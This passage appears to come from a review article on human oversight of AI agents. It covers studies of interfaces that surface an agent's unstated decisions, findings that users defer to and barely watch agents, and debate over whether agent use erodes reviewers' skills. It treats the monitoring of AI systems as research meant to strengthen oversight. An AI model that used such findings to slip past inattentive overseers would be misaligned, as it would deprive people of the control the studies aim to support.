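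*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, is about the minutes people spend waiting for an agent. In interviews, 10 of 12 daily users said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found its reasoning trace illegible. One said, "I basically trust it." The researchers built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's that points out decisions the user never specified. For example, if the agent chose a formula for the number of dishes while building a potluck dinner app, Sidecar would show that choice on a card. Sixteen people did tasks with and without Sidecar.

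Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, gives figures for both studies.

| | Several analyses shown (48 people) | Sidecar (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Weight on the extreme result fell by 0.63 standard deviations | – |
| Alternatives | – | Median rating for considering new ones rose from 4 to 6 |
| Time | About 138 seconds more to review | Median wait of 76 seconds, compared with 72 |
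| Effort | Higher mental load | Median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 |

Sidecar users also spent less of the wait in other browser tabs, 13% instead of 35%. These results show that people were more engaged, but not that they rejected more bad decisions. Sidecar combined a chat, decision cards and suggestions for what to do next, so any of these could have caused the change.

Both displays supply foils. When an agent reports only what it did, the overseer has to imagine the alternatives, and people seldom do. A card that reads "the agent assumed the children are residents" invites the teacher to ask what the price would be if they weren't. A display of several analyses also shows the results under different choices. Unlike the contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment, it includes no argument for the agent's choice.

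The results don't show that people understood the choices any better, though. Anyone who sees one extreme number and several moderate ones has a reason to move toward the middle, even without reading how the analyses differ. Most of the benefits also shrank when people saw nine analyses instead of three, perhaps because nine were too many to compare.

In Anthropic's trial, the four decisions allowed 16 combinations. If the agent had shown a few of these combinations and the estimate each produced, the analysts would have seen whether the recommendation depended on how productivity was measured. Nobody has tested such a display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an analyst who wanted a particular answer could use it to pick the combination that gave that answer.

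Much depends on who draws up the alternatives. In the Washington study, they came from a set of choices that experts had validated. An agent that has to list its own assumptions may leave out those it didn't recognize as assumptions, and the aquarium price could be wrong for that reason. Asking the user before starting the work has the same weakness and also interrupts them. Neither study compared the two approaches.

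### Do agents wear down the skills of their overseers?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that better displays address only part of the problem. They say that reliable oversight needs mental abilities that decline with extended use of AI, and that current agent designs contribute to the decline. They want developers to give overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's capabilities, through interfaces that support critical judgment and working practices that keep skills from fading. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about a growing gap between what people can produce with AI and what they understand.

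Skill probably matters. The advanced programmers caught more silent defects, and *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found something similar among 20 professionals who used an agent for a data science test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided up the task and examined the agent's output, though they completed less of the test.

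There is less evidence that agents erode existing skills. UT Austin's *AI & Our Work* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 junior software engineers learned a new Python library, and those with AI scored 17 percentage points lower on mastery. But the trial tested how well engineers gained a new skill, not whether they lost an existing one, and the effect depended on how they used the AI. The result is more worrying for companies that expect their junior engineers to become reviewers than for those whose reviewers already have 20 years of experience.

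In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, participants who often used agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who didn't, although a comparison of 36 people could miss a gradual decline. All participants together fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first solutions had failed. They recognized more of the defects without checking more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and they may also have learned to expect traps. Few overseers outside a laboratory get such prompt feedback.

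The experiments on the two displays can't settle the argument, because Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with extended use and neither experiment followed people for months. Extra effort could keep overseers practiced at making judgments, or it could lead them to close the panel after a week. One of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed expected to react to prominent prompts with "don't tell me what to do." *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), itself a three-month study, notes that experiments on how people work with AI are typically short and often don't deal with oversight specifically.

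A company that uses coding agents could collect better evidence by planting known defects in copies of the agents' changes, telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed, and tracking the share they caught over a year. If that share fell for reviewers with an agent but not for others of similar experience, Mitchell and colleagues would have much stronger support. The feedback might also slow the decline, so a fair test would need some reviewers who don't receive it.
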